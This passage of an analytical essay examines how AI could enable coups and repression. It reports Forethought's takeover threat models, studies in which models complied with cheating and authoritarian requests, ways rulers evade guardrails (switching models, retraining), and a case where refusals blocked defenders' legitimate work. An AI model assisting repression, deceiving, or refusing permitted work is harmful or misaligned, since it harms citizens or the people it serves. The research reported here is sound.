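4. Some of these systems will have singular loyalty, because leaders press for it and it is hard to specify anything better.
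5. A leader can then give orders that soldiers and officials would have refused, including an order to seize power.
6. After the takeover, strikes and mass disobedience lose their force because machines can do the strikers' work. The leader can even replace the people who helped him.

According to Forethought, the fourth step doesn't require anyone to ask openly for robots that ignore the law, which a parliament would be unlikely to approve. In one of its scenarios, an army buys robot soldiers in a hurry during a confrontation with a rival power. The designers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, who is the commander-in-chief, but don't settle which comes first in a conflict. In another, a popular president replaces officials with AI systems that make only minimal legal checks. Some officials resign in protest, a traditional way to resist, but this speeds up his plan because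 he was going to replace them anyway.

The fifth step does not require a fully automated army. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Mature democracies rarely have them, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Hume's point about expectations applies to these soldiers but would not apply to robots. A human army still in its barracks might fight for the constitution, but its commanders would have to decide quickly whether to attack machines that cannot be demoralized.

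A president could also gain a great deal of power without robots. Governments have many legal powers they seldom use because they lack staff. With enough cheap AI labour, a government could audit every opponent's taxes and prosecute their every minor offence while leaving its friends alone. Each case might be lawful, and the officials who might once have objected to the pattern, including electoral commission staff, could be among the people replaced.

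The last step requires the most from the technology. Arendt thought that Stalin's successors gave up mass terror largely because they saw that it would paralyse the country. A ruler who wanted to ignore a general strike would need to have machines that could grow food, repair power lines and drive trains before the strike began. Until rulers have such machines, Sharp's theory applies to the economy even if it no longer applies to the police.

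Forethought acknowledges that its three risks (singular loyalty, secret loyalty, and a few people's exclusive access to the most powerful AI) all depend on capabilities far beyond those of early 2025. AI would have to surpass top experts in fields such as weapons design, military control, strategy, public administration and hacking, and cheap robots would have to follow. Forethought cites an estimate that a humanoid robot costs about 18 dollars an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below one dollar, but those robots cannot yet do everything a person can. In April 2025 Forethought considered it plausible that AI would surpass human experts within five or ten years. Singular loyalty becomes dangerous only if institutions also deploy these systems, which may take longer than inventing them.

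### How far automation had gone by late 2026

By late 2026, AI had advanced much further in computer work than in physical work. No army or police force was known to have replaced its soldiers or officers with robots, and no national government was known to run a ministry without officials. Forethought wrote that military AI in 2025 was built to follow instructions and that its human operators were responsible for keeping its use legal.

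Governments began to automate the selection of targets earlier than the use of force. Lavender in Gaza and the police system in Weiyuan helped select people to pursue, but soldiers and police officers still went after them. The ruler therefore still depends on people with guns, but many of the people who would have known enough about a case to object are no longer involved. An officer may have someone's address and photograph without knowing the reason for the arrest.

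Remotely piloted weapons weaken the check on rulers even though they still need human operators. In Ukraine, both sides use huge numbers of small drones, mostly flown by pilots some distance away, though software guides some drones over the final stretch. In Milgram's experiments, obedience fell to 40 per cent when the volunteer could both see and hear the victim, and to 30 per cent when he had to force the victim's hand onto an electric plate. When he could neither see nor hear the victim, obedience was much higher than in the standard version. The comparison is imperfect because a drone pilot sees his target on a screen, sometimes in painful detail, but he does not have to stand within reach of a crowd that includes his neighbours.

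Governments can already enforce some administrative orders with hardly any people. Harari tells Spotmedia that when Iran's dress-code cameras catch a woman driving without a headscarf, the penalties can include losing the car. Somebody may still have to take the car away, but nobody has to stop the driver and argue with her. Democracies have had related failures with much simpler software. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's "Robodebt" scheme compared welfare payments with averaged tax records and demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people, often without an official checking the case first. The government later conceded that debts calculated in this way had no proper legal basis. A program sent the demands, so no official had to be willing to send an unlawful one to a particular person.

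These examples fall well short of Forethought's scenarios, but they show that a government can remove people from part of a chain of command without AI that could do every job in it. The number of refusals this prevents depends on which people the government removes. If it automated a riot squad's payroll, for example, the squad's officers could still refuse to fire at a crowd.

### Technicians, suppliers and powerful servants

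A ruler with a robot army would still depend on people to build the drones, update their software, charge their batteries and replace their rotors. In the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013), Roger Berkowitz accepts that no tyrant is fully autonomous, but argues that programmers and electricians can justify their jobs to themselves far more easily than soldiers and secret agents can.

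Evidence from Browning's book supports him. When Milgram gave volunteers a subsidiary task and had someone else deliver the shocks, almost all of them obeyed. Men from Battalion 101 who could hardly bear to talk about the shooting at Józefów showed little sense of responsibility when they later described forcing people onto trains to the death camps. They often said that they had only stood in the police cordon. A technician who maintains a fleet of drones is even further removed and may not know what the next flight is for.

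Refusal by technicians also takes longer to work. An attack fails immediately if soldiers refuse to fire, but drones can keep flying after mechanics walk out until parts and batteries run low, and a ruler who expects trouble can stock up. Technicians could disable the fleet at once, but only if they knew about the plan in advance and acted together. Their strikes therefore offer more protection against a long dictatorship than against a coup that is over in two days.

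Suppliers abroad are harder for a ruler to intimidate. Geedge's shortage of chips limited its surveillance tools, and any government that needs foreign chips, spare parts or software updates depends on someone abroad being willing to sell them. This check applies mainly to countries that import their technology, and would restrain a leader of the United States or China much less. Even for importing countries, an ally or a smuggler may be willing to supply what they need.

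Another objection is Harari's warning to dictators about powerful AI subordinates. He told Spotmedia that an AI would have to outmanoeuvre courts, a legislature, state governors and the press to take over a democracy, but in a dictatorship it might only have to manipulate "a single paranoid individual". If dictators believe this, they have a strong reason to automate slowly and keep some human guards.

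A ruler could come to depend on obedient AI, even though it would not plot against him. If AI systems write all his reports and nobody else has seen the evidence, he cannot easily tell when they are wrong. He also has to trust the engineers who train and update them. A Roman emperor had to keep thousands of guards content, whereas a ruler with an automated army might have to worry about a few dozen people who could change whom it obeyed. Those few dozen would be easier to pay and watch than an army, but any one of them might be able to do more damage than a disloyal general.

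The public could take little comfort from an engineer or an AI system seizing control from the ruler, because the new controller would inherit the same obedient police and army. By contrast, when Romanian soldiers changed sides, they joined a crowd that wanted the dictator gone, and the new government still needed soldiers who were willing to obey it.

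## Whether AI systems refuse orders that people would refuse

Developers can train an AI model to refuse some requests, whereas a radio transmitter broadcasts whatever its owner chooses. If models reliably refused unlawful orders, an AI workforce might restrain a ruler better than soldiers and officials did. Researchers have begun to test how readily models cheat, assist repression and help people take power. In 2026 a dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon raised the question of who should decide what a model may be used for.

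### Orders to cheat

Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues gave people and machines the same orders and compared how often each obeyed. This comparison was part of a set of 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, published in Nature in 2025. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development summarises the results in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*. Many of the studies used the die-roll task, in which participants see a die land, report the number, and earn more for higher numbers, so they can make more money by reporting a higher number than they rolled.

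Participants wrote instructions for an agent that would report the rolls on their behalf. GPT-4 and other people carried out the instructions, and the people could earn a bonus by doing what the writer wanted. When the instructions were fully dishonest, such as a plain request to cheat for the most money, people complied 42 per cent of the time and GPT-4 93 per cent. In a second task, where participants gained by understating their income for tax, the figures were 26 per cent for people and 61 per cent for GPT-4. Both people and GPT-4 followed honest instructions in more than 96 per cent of cases, so carelessness alone does not explain why people complied less often with dishonest ones.

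The researchers then tried to make the models more honest. General encouragement to behave ethically, based on developers' claims about their models, often failed. The most effective method was a sentence in the user's instructions that explicitly forbade cheating at that task. This would not protect against a ruler, because he or his staff would write the instructions.

The studies tested GPT-4, which came out in 2023, and GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, which date from 2024. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often a model from late 2026 would agree to cheat.

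The human figures are also a poor guide to what people do under a dictatorship. The participants were refusing a stranger's request to cheat for a small sum, with no commander watching and no comrades to let down. Browning estimates that 80 to 90 per cent of the policemen ordered to kill at Józefów did so. The experiments show that the models lacked many people's reluctance to cheat, but they do not show that people would refuse repressive orders more often than a model would.

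The other half of the research, on the people who give the instructions, may matter more for government. When participants reported their own rolls, 95 per cent were honest. When they had to tell a machine which number to report for each roll, about 75 per cent were honest. When they chose whether to train the machine on data from an honest or a dishonest player, about half were. When they only set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", between 12 and 16 per cent were.

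The people who turned the dial did not have to ask for a lie. In the same way, an interior minister could tell an AI system to minimise unrest without ordering anyone's arrest. The system would then have no unlawful order to refuse, and would have to detect that its own plan was unlawful. Ministers also give officials vague goals, but an official who turns such a goal into a list of people to arrest knows what he is doing and may object.

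### Requests to help with repression

In March 2026, the political scientist Andrew Hall tested whether AI models would resist authoritarian requests in *The Dictatorship Eval*. He wrote 138 scenarios based on the methods of past authoritarian governments, including mass surveillance and disinformation. Some involved AI companies instead of governments, such as a request to search user data for a company's critics. The scenarios had six levels of difficulty, ranging from open requests to routine programming jobs in which only the surrounding code showed that the software served an authoritarian purpose. Other AI models scored each response out of five, and Hall counted a score of four or more as resistance.

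The five models differed widely in how they responded to direct requests. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 resisted all of them, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most. xAI's Grok 4 complied with half, and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2 complied with nearly 80 per cent. GPT-5.4 declined to build a system that would disrupt protests and identify the organisers by their faces. DeepSeek agreed to design a "Civic Responsibility Score" that rewarded citizens for sharing government content and punished them for joining unauthorised protests.

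When the purpose was visible only in the code, all five models complied almost every time. GPT-5.4 fixed a fault in a social credit database without questioning what the database was for. In a rare exception, Claude Opus 4.6 refused to improve software for identifying political dissidents and disrupting their activities.

This weakness matters because an established police state would already have the software and would want someone to maintain it, so it would seldom need to explain its aims to a model. Milgram's results for subsidiary tasks suggest that human programmers might do no better, though Hall did not test any. But a programmer who repairs a database of dissidents remembers it and can tell a journalist years later, whereas a model normally keeps no memory of the job unless its operator stores one.

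As of March, Hall had not yet checked the AI judges that produced his scores against human raters. The scoring also rewards only resistance, so a model that refused every request would get full marks.

Developers have since begun to use the test. In May, Anthropic (2026) published a system card, its report on tests before release, for Claude Opus 4.8. Hall's newsletter, Free Systems, reported that these tests included his own, under the name "Undermining liberal democracy". It also reported that Opus 4.8 did better than earlier models, that Anthropic's more powerful Mythos seemed to do better still, and that Anthropic was using the scenarios to train its models as well as to evaluate them. Hall wants future scenarios kept secret because a model can do well on scenarios it has trained on without becoming any better at recognising new ones.

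By July 2026 the test's public leaderboard used 103 scenarios held back from developers. Live in the Future's *The Alignment Tax*, a blog post, copied the scores of 20 models, including these:

| Model | Developer | Scenarios resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 91.3% |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 90.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 88.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 86.4% |
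| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 85.4% |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 66.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 53.4% |
| GLM 5.2 | Zhipu AI | 46.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 11.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 0.0% |

The post is not very reliable. Its breakdown by difficulty shows Llama 4 Maverick resisting every direct request, which cannot be right if the model's overall score was zero, though the totals do correspond to whole numbers of scenarios out of 103. Opus 4.8 resisted two fewer of these unseen scenarios than Opus 4.7, so the improvement that Anthropic found did not clearly carry over to them.

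Resistance appears to depend heavily on each developer's choices. Kimi K3 resisted about eight times as many requests as DeepSeek V4 Pro, though both are Chinese. Grok's score rose from 25.2 per cent in version 4.20 to 37.9 in version 4.3 and 66 in version 4.5. A developer that can raise the score this much between versions could presumably also lower it. A model can also score high without siding with the public. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Kimi refused to help Chinese citizens with a lawful petition.

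*The Alignment Tax* argues that training a model to refuse dictators also makes it refuse useful work. Its own figures suggest otherwise for ability, since Claude Fable 5 had the highest coding score and tied for the highest resistance. But the post also describes a case in which refusals did block useful work. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When staff asked leading commercial models to analyse the attack, the models' guardrails blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff used GLM 5.2 on their own computers instead. If refusals blocked a police force's legitimate work, it would have the same reason to switch to a more permissive model, which it could then use for anything.

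A ruler may lose little by switching models. According to the post, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro both solved 80.6 per cent of the problems on a standard coding test. Suppose a ruler can use both Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and sends each request that one refuses to the other. The share of requests that both refuse cannot be higher than DeepSeek's 11.7 per cent, however the refusals overlap. The refusal rate that matters to the ruler is therefore that of the most willing model that is good enough for the job, and a stricter competitor does not raise it.

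### Requests to take power

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models become more reluctant as more power is at stake. The researchers gave 24 models, half American and half Chinese, 576 requests in English. In some requests, the user wanted to gain power without taking it from anybody. In others, the user wanted someone else to lose power, or wanted to take that power for himself, which the researchers call power grabbing. Another 192 requests did not involve a shift in power but were of kinds that models often refuse, such as dark fiction.

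Models refused 3.1 per cent of requests to gain power at nobody's expense, 14.5 per cent of requests to reduce somebody else's power, and 23.6 per cent of power grabs. All 24 models showed this ranking. Refusal of power grabs also rose with the number of people who would lose out, from 13.8 per cent when the target was an individual to 41.3 per cent when it was a whole society. Refusal did not rise in this way for requests that moved no power, so the involvement of a society does not by itself explain the increase.

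This is encouraging, since a would-be dictator wants to seize power over a society. It is less encouraging that the user's existing power made no detectable difference to how often models refused a power grab. The researchers found a modest effect only when they pooled all the requests that shifted power. A restraint on rulers ought to be strictest with people who already dominate, because they have the best chance of succeeding.

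The refusal rates do not measure how likely AI systems are to stop a coup. The requests mentioned no harmful or illegal means, and people often try to gain power over others lawfully, for example by seeking a promotion that would displace their boss or a licence that a competitor holds. Refusing 41.3 per cent of lawful requests may well be excessive. The researchers also recorded only the first answer, not what a persistent user could get, and they switched off the models' reasoning. In a preliminary check of eight models, turning reasoning on lowered the average refusal rate.

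In *PowerBench*, the odds of refusal roughly doubled for requests to shift power when the requester said it was an AI agent. If a ruler's agents handed work to one another, some might refuse requests they would have accepted from a person. But Martorell and colleagues point out that the agents would then have an incentive to pose as humans. An obedient agent would pose as a human if its controller told it to.

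### Refusing as a soldier might

Anthropic has given the fullest public account of why a model should refuse such requests. Its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, sets out the values and behaviour that the company tries to train into the model. It instructs Claude not to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters or an employee might refuse to break competition law. The argument is that seizures of power have always needed many people's cooperation, and AI could end that dependence by replacing their labour. Claude should therefore regard itself as one of these "many hands" and refuse to help.

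The constitution tells Claude to judge whether a use of power is legitimate by considering whether someone is gaining it by a fair process, whether courts, elections and the press can still hold that person to account, and whether he is acting openly. These are sensible tests, but a model often has poor evidence for applying them. The militiamen in Leipzig could see the crowd for themselves, whereas a model usually has only the text and data that somebody gives it. A controller who wants an arrest list can include a forged court order with the request.

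Under the constitution, Claude can decline to take part, as a conscientious objector does, but it should not lie to the people responsible for it, sabotage their work or resist retraining. Anthropic has a good reason for this limit, because nobody can yet verify that a model's judgement is sound, and a model that fought its controllers whenever it thought them illegitimate would be dangerous if it were wrong. But the limit also means that the people who can retrain the model can remove its refusal, whereas an army can shoot a soldier who refuses but cannot quickly make him willing to obey.

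The document applies to Anthropic's general-access models. The company has said that some specialised models do not fully fit it, and governments are among the customers most likely to want such models.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and since March 2025 the Pentagon has had its own version, Claude Gov. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

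On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. On 27 February President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it.

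The dispute was about a contract, not a model's disobedience. The court found that Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, and could not alter it or shut it down once it was running on military systems. The nearest example of disobedience in the record is from 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency. Anthropic worked with the government to enable those uses, which shows that a developer can readily relax refusals for a customer with a good reason.

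Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". One of his under secretaries, Emil Michael, said the company wanted the Pentagon to call Anthropic for permission in real time whenever the Pentagon needed an exception. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its terms of use.

The best argument against such a veto is that voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. Welcoming one of the government's court victories, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company", as quoted by MeriTalk. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. He objects to a supplier providing technology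 the military depends on and then keeping control over lawful uses of it, because commanders cannot plan around that. Hall presents a more general argument. A request to "streamline content moderation workflows" could be routine administration or part of a system of repression, and a model often cannot distinguish the two. He attributes this argument to people who think elected governments and courts should decide such questions, though he believes both sides are partly right.

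This argument is strong where courts and elections work, but much weaker against a leader who is trying to escape them, since he may control what counts as lawful. Anthropic made a milder form of this point to the Pentagon, arguing that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law might not rule them out. Its objection to autonomous weapons was more practical, and closer to a manufacturer's safety warning than to a political veto, because it did not think Claude could yet do the job reliably.

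A Pentagon spokesman, quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the two restrictions would have changed little of what it did, and the quarrel was mainly about who had the right to impose them.

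Amodei also accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. A company that does this is like an official who resigns rather than a general who blocks an order. The Pentagon could turn to OpenAI, which announced its own agreement at about the time of the break, but Hegseth still allowed up to six months for the changeover. Anthropic's refusal could therefore have delayed the Pentagon by months at most, and by less if the Pentagon had already prepared a replacement.

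The punishment may influence other companies more than the lost contract does. A supplier may decide that refusing is worth the loss of one customer, but probably not the loss of every customer that works for the military. Anthropic has made a similar argument in court, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

The courts have so far disagreed, partly because the government relied on two different laws. On 27 August 2026 the California court ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. The court noted that officials had kept negotiating with the company after declaring it a danger, and were discussing using its new model, Mythos, in sensitive work. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon on a designation under the other law. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court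 says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reports that the decision allows the Pentagon to keep removing Claude from its systems and to bar it from defence work.

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude not to perform tasks the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary. At the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, he had worried that the model was unpredictable, and Judge Neomi Rao had called it a "fundamental black box". The California court had partly answered this concern by finding that Anthropic could not change a model already in use and that the Pentagon tested each new one before approving it. But tests can miss things, and a future version could refuse tasks that earlier ones performed. By Katsas's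 reasoning, the trained refusals that Anthropic presents as a safeguard can justify a government in excluding the company.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to the rehearing, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

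Unlike a refusal by one soldier or one member of a broadcaster's staff, a company's veto over the use of its AI model covers every copy at once. But it leaves the decision to a few executives, so a ruler has to persuade, threaten or replace only them. Those executives may also abuse their position, since they control the model before any government does.

### Whoever controls the model

Hall concedes in Free Systems that anyone who runs a leading AI company, or holds high enough office, can always find a way past guardrails, and he does not claim that they can solve this problem. His test measures the model that the public can use, so the score would stay the same even if a company's leader had a private version without the guardrails.

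A government can get around a model's refusals in several ways. It can choose a model that is more likely to comply, and DeepSeek's score shows that such models exist. It can download a model and retrain it, as Waight and colleagues did with Llama 2. It can also try to compel a developer, as Hegseth threatened to do under a law meant for national emergencies. Hall concludes that the restraints on those in power have to come from outside the model.

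Trained refusal therefore counters the premise that AI will be obedient, but only while the guardrails last. It still has some value, because removing them takes time and the help of engineers, any of whom might refuse or leak the plan. Honecker gave his order the day before the march in Leipzig. If he had relied on machines with sound guardrails, he could hardly have had them retrained by the following evening, and they might have refused more dependably than his militiamen did. But a ruler who planned a year ahead could have an obedient version built first.

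## Public broadcasts and private conversations: coordination and detection

A broadcast gives everyone the same message. Listeners know that others are hearing it too, which helps them act together, and foreign governments can record it and notice when the message changes. Private conversations with an AI system normally don't have these effects.

### Common knowledge

Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else knows it. If every officer in a garrison privately thinks the president is finished, each may still obey because he believes no one else thinks so. If they then all watch together as the president loses his way in a live speech, they learn little new about him, but each officer now knows what the others saw.

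The psychologist Steven Pinker, interviewed by Social Science Space, says that autocrats fear common knowledge of their failings because no regime has enough force to intimidate every citizen. Common knowledge in theory requires an endless chain of people knowing what others know, but in practice people track only a few links and treat an event that everybody witnessed as enough.

EGAP's *How Media Influence Social Norms* describes an experiment in Mexico that separated the effect of a message from the effect of hearing it in public. Some people heard an audio soap opera against violence towards women at a community meeting or over a village loudspeaker, and others got it on a CD to play at home. The public versions changed people's views of what was acceptable, while the CD had no detectable effect. This is only one experiment, and chatbots clearly can change opinions in private. But norms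 depend on what people expect their neighbours to tolerate, and people can't learn that from a recording they play at home.

The Nazis' listening rooms and factory loudspeakers may have done more than make up for a shortage of radios, because a worker in a canteen could see that his workmates were hearing Hitler too and that nobody objected.

### Why plotters want the radio station

The political scientist Naunihal Singh also treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others choose. His book *Seizing Power* draws on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and data on 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* notes his debt to Michael Chwe, who studied how public rituals create common knowledge.

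In an interview reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn’t Good for Coups* (2019), Singh says that officers deciding which side to join want above all to avoid a civil war. Suppose one commander prefers the plotters and a second prefers the government, but both would rather be on the same side than fight each other. The table gives invented values for each outcome, with the first commander's value listed first.

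| | Second backs the plotters | Second backs the government |
|---|---|---|
| First backs the plotters | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| First backs the government | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Suppose the second commander thinks the first will back the plotters with probability q. His expected payoff is q if he joins the plotters and 2 × (1 − q) if he stays with the government, so he does best to join a coup he dislikes if q is more than two-thirds. By the same reasoning, the first commander will abandon a coup he likes if he thinks the chance that the second will join is less than one-third.

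Each commander's estimate depends on what he thinks the other expects, so persuading them separately may not be enough. A broadcast can change both estimates at once. Singh advises plotters to claim that the whole army is already behind them and that resistance is futile, because "if you can convince people that's the case, it becomes the case." He said in GZERO Media's *Why Juan Guaidó’s “Coup” Failed* that the real audience is the army, not the public. In WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumer's Handbook*, he says plotters also need to silence the stations they are not using so that nobody can contradict them.

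In 2019 the Venezuelan opposition leader Juan Guaidó called on the army to abandon President Nicolás Maduro. He made the announcement on Twitter at dawn, with a few low-ranking soldiers behind him. A commander who saw it could not tell how many other commanders had seen it, and most had good reason not to follow Guaidó's account, since military intelligence might notice. Coups are usually over in hours, but Singh told GZERO Media that a viral tweet reaches about 2 per cent of the population over five days.

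Controlling a station does not guarantee that a coup will succeed. In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, the political scientist Beth Rabinowitz points out that the 2016 plotters in Turkey captured the state broadcaster and still failed. They had not silenced everyone else in time. President Erdoğan called people into the streets by video call on CNN Türk, where a presenter held her phone up to the camera. The call used private technology, but it mattered because a television station broadcast it.

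Rabinowitz's better objection is Ghana's failed coup of 1967, in which the plotters controlled the message until mid-ranking officers loyal to the government arrested them. She also suggests that plotters may find it easier to capture a station, and to sound convincing, when the government is already unpopular. If so, the broadcast is partly a result of the coup's strength. Little (2017) adds in *Coordination, Learning, and Coups* that a government's history can coordinate officers without any broadcast. If the government has survived earlier attempts, the officers all know it is strong, and each may stay loyal because he expects the others to, even if he dislikes the government.

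### Algiers, April 1961

In April 1961 France had about 500,000 soldiers in Algeria, many of them conscripts, and President Charles de Gaulle had announced that he would negotiate with the Algerian nationalists. On the night of 21 April, four generals who wanted to keep Algeria French took Algiers with a single regiment of paratroopers. According to the Global Nonviolent Action Database, they also took over all the radio stations and newspapers in the colony. *The Algiers Putsch* (Vaïsse 2021) quotes their announcement that "The army has seized control of Algeria and the Sahara". This exaggerated what one regiment had done, but it was the kind of claim that Singh recommends, and at first it had some success. Many soldiers did not know whom to support, and loyal commanders hesitated to start a civil war.

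The generals who led the coup in Algiers could not control radio stations outside Algeria. According to a dispatch from the Swiss consul in Algiers, published in Diplomatic Documents of Switzerland (2007), the consulates could not telephone, telegraph or write to anyone abroad. But on the first morning, while Radio Algiers was silent, the consul learned from a station in mainland France that the generals had taken the city.

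Conscripts could hear those stations too. According to Brazzoduro's *Le transistor pendant la guerre d'Algérie*, transistor radios were new and ran for up to six months on torch batteries, and soldiers who could not afford their own pooled their money to buy one. They often listened in groups, and most preferred the pop music of stations such as Radio Monte-Carlo to the army's own programmes. On Sunday 23 April de Gaulle appeared in uniform, assumed full powers, and forbade every French citizen, and soldiers first of all, to carry out the rebels' orders. Radio Monte-Carlo repeated the speech every hour.

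A conscript already reluctant to follow the generals now knew that the rest of his barracks had heard the same order. Most loyal conscripts stayed in their barracks. Pilots flew more than half of the transport and fighter planes out of Algeria, and other pilots pretended their planes had broken down. Soldiers lost orders on purpose and civil servants hid files. On 25 April the police, who had supported the generals, changed sides, and the coup collapsed that night. The Swiss consul reported that at the end the generals could not address the crowd because they had no microphone.

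The French information minister, Louis Terrenoire, called this a "victory of transistors". Brazzoduro thinks the phrase excessive, and the failure had other causes. Ten million workers in France went on strike for an hour, the government blockaded the colony, and some forces had prepared in advance. In *Alger ne répond plus*, Mouillé (2016) recalls that he warned of a settlers' revolt with army support when he was a gendarmerie officer, and that the gendarmes planned for it in secret so that the army could not neutralise them.

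De Gaulle's second speech had much less effect. On 25 April he called on loyal troops to fire on the rebels, and none did. When the two sides met, the loyal troops often retreated. His broadcasts helped soldiers do together what many already wanted to do, but could not make them kill other French soldiers.

### Moscow, August 1991

On 19 August 1991, Soviet viewers woke to *Swan Lake*, interrupted by newsreaders announcing that a State Emergency Committee had taken over from Mikhail Gorbachev, who was supposedly ill. The Moscow Times' *On This Day in 1991 a Coup Was Attempted in Moscow* (2019) describes the committee as eight conservative members of the Communist Party. *Televorot* (Bonnell and Freidin, 1993) reports that the chief editor of the evening news was woken by 2 a.m. and that paratroopers surrounded the television centre at dawn. The committee allowed only nine newspapers to appear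 and later banned the stations of the Russian republic, whose president, Boris Yeltsin, led the resistance. According to The Strategy Bridge, all the top officers supported the coup, so relative military strength does not easily explain its failure.

The committee's first mistake was to hold a press conference that went out live, possibly without its members realising. A 24-year-old reporter, Tatiana Malkina, asked them whether they understood that they had carried out a coup (Columbia Journalism Review, 2011). That evening the news programme *Vremya* read out the committee's decrees and then showed Yeltsin standing on a tank and crowds building barricades. Bonnell and Freidin give its usual audience as 150 million, or more than 80 per cent of Soviet adults. An officer might already have heard about the resistance from foreign radio, but now he could assume that almost everyone he served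 with knew about it too. Sergei Medvedev, who made the report, lost his job but had it back by Wednesday.

In *How I Remember the Putsch*, Kiselyov (2011) gives more credit to a bulletin at three o'clock the next afternoon. A young newsreader on the main state channel reported Yeltsin's decrees against the coup, the foreign condemnations and the protests in other cities. Commanders of the army and of Alpha, a special forces unit, were waiting at their bases for orders to storm Yeltsin's headquarters. In Kiselyov's account, they saw on official television that the coup was falling apart, and their loyalty shifted towards Yeltsin.

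Kiselyov was a news anchor on a rival channel and wrote this 20 years later, so it is one participant's view. He also thinks many generals and officials backed Yeltsin because they expected to gain power and property from the old system's collapse. Officers did refuse orders to move against Yeltsin, but nobody can say how many would have obeyed if television had kept showing only *Swan Lake*.

The failure of both coups depended on broadcasts that the plotters had tried to prevent. In Algiers, the broadcast came from transmitters beyond their reach. In Moscow, it came from a building full of their soldiers, because the soldiers could not run a news programme and some of the staff who could did not support the committee. If a language model had chosen and written the news items, the committee would have needed fewer of those staff.

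### What private conversations cannot do

Suppose the committee had controlled a popular AI assistant instead of *Vremya*. Each officer asks it what is going on, and it convincingly tells each of them that the coup has already succeeded. An officer may believe the assistant and still not know what it has told the commander at the next base. If he knows that it can tell different people different things, he has even less reason to assume that the other commander heard the same account. His estimate of what that commander will do, which is what matters in Singh's game, therefore hardly changes.

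Relying on private AI conversations is a weakness for a ruler, especially in a crisis, when he needs to show everyone at once that he is still in charge. In 2019 Maduro took 12 hours to appear on television, and Singh thought the delay made him look weak. A ruler could tell an assistant to put the same statement on every phone at the same moment, but that would be a broadcast, and his opponents would see it too.

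In a 2016 preface to *Coup d'État*, his handbook for plotters, Edward Luttwak wrote that capturing "the radio station" no longer gains much. Even small countries may have a dozen stations, and different people see different things on social media. A divided audience makes it harder for plotters to convince the public, but also harder for a president to rally the public against them, as de Gaulle did.

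A ruler who acquires AI can still use television for public displays of strength, while using AI for private persuasion. Private conversations also make it harder for his opponents to coordinate. A million people might complain to an assistant about the same shortage without learning that anybody else had complained, while the operator could count them all. Liu and colleagues explain that protest is dangerous when few people are likely to join, so people's willingness to take part depends on what they expect others to do. In Leipzig, anyone on the ring road could see how many others had joined.

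Obedient machines would not need common knowledge. A robot that follows its controller does so regardless of whether the rest of the army will join in or which side will win. Singh's interviews suggest that coups are seldom bloody because officers are unwilling to sacrifice their men to a lost cause, and robots would remove that reluctance. The controller could give the order without telling the country that he had already won. De Gaulle's speech on Radio Monte-Carlo would have made no difference to robots unless their developers had trained them to put the law before their controller.

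If an army still had some human soldiers, the machines could seize the capital, but the controller would still need a broadcast to persuade human regiments elsewhere that resistance was futile.

### Monitoring foreign broadcasts

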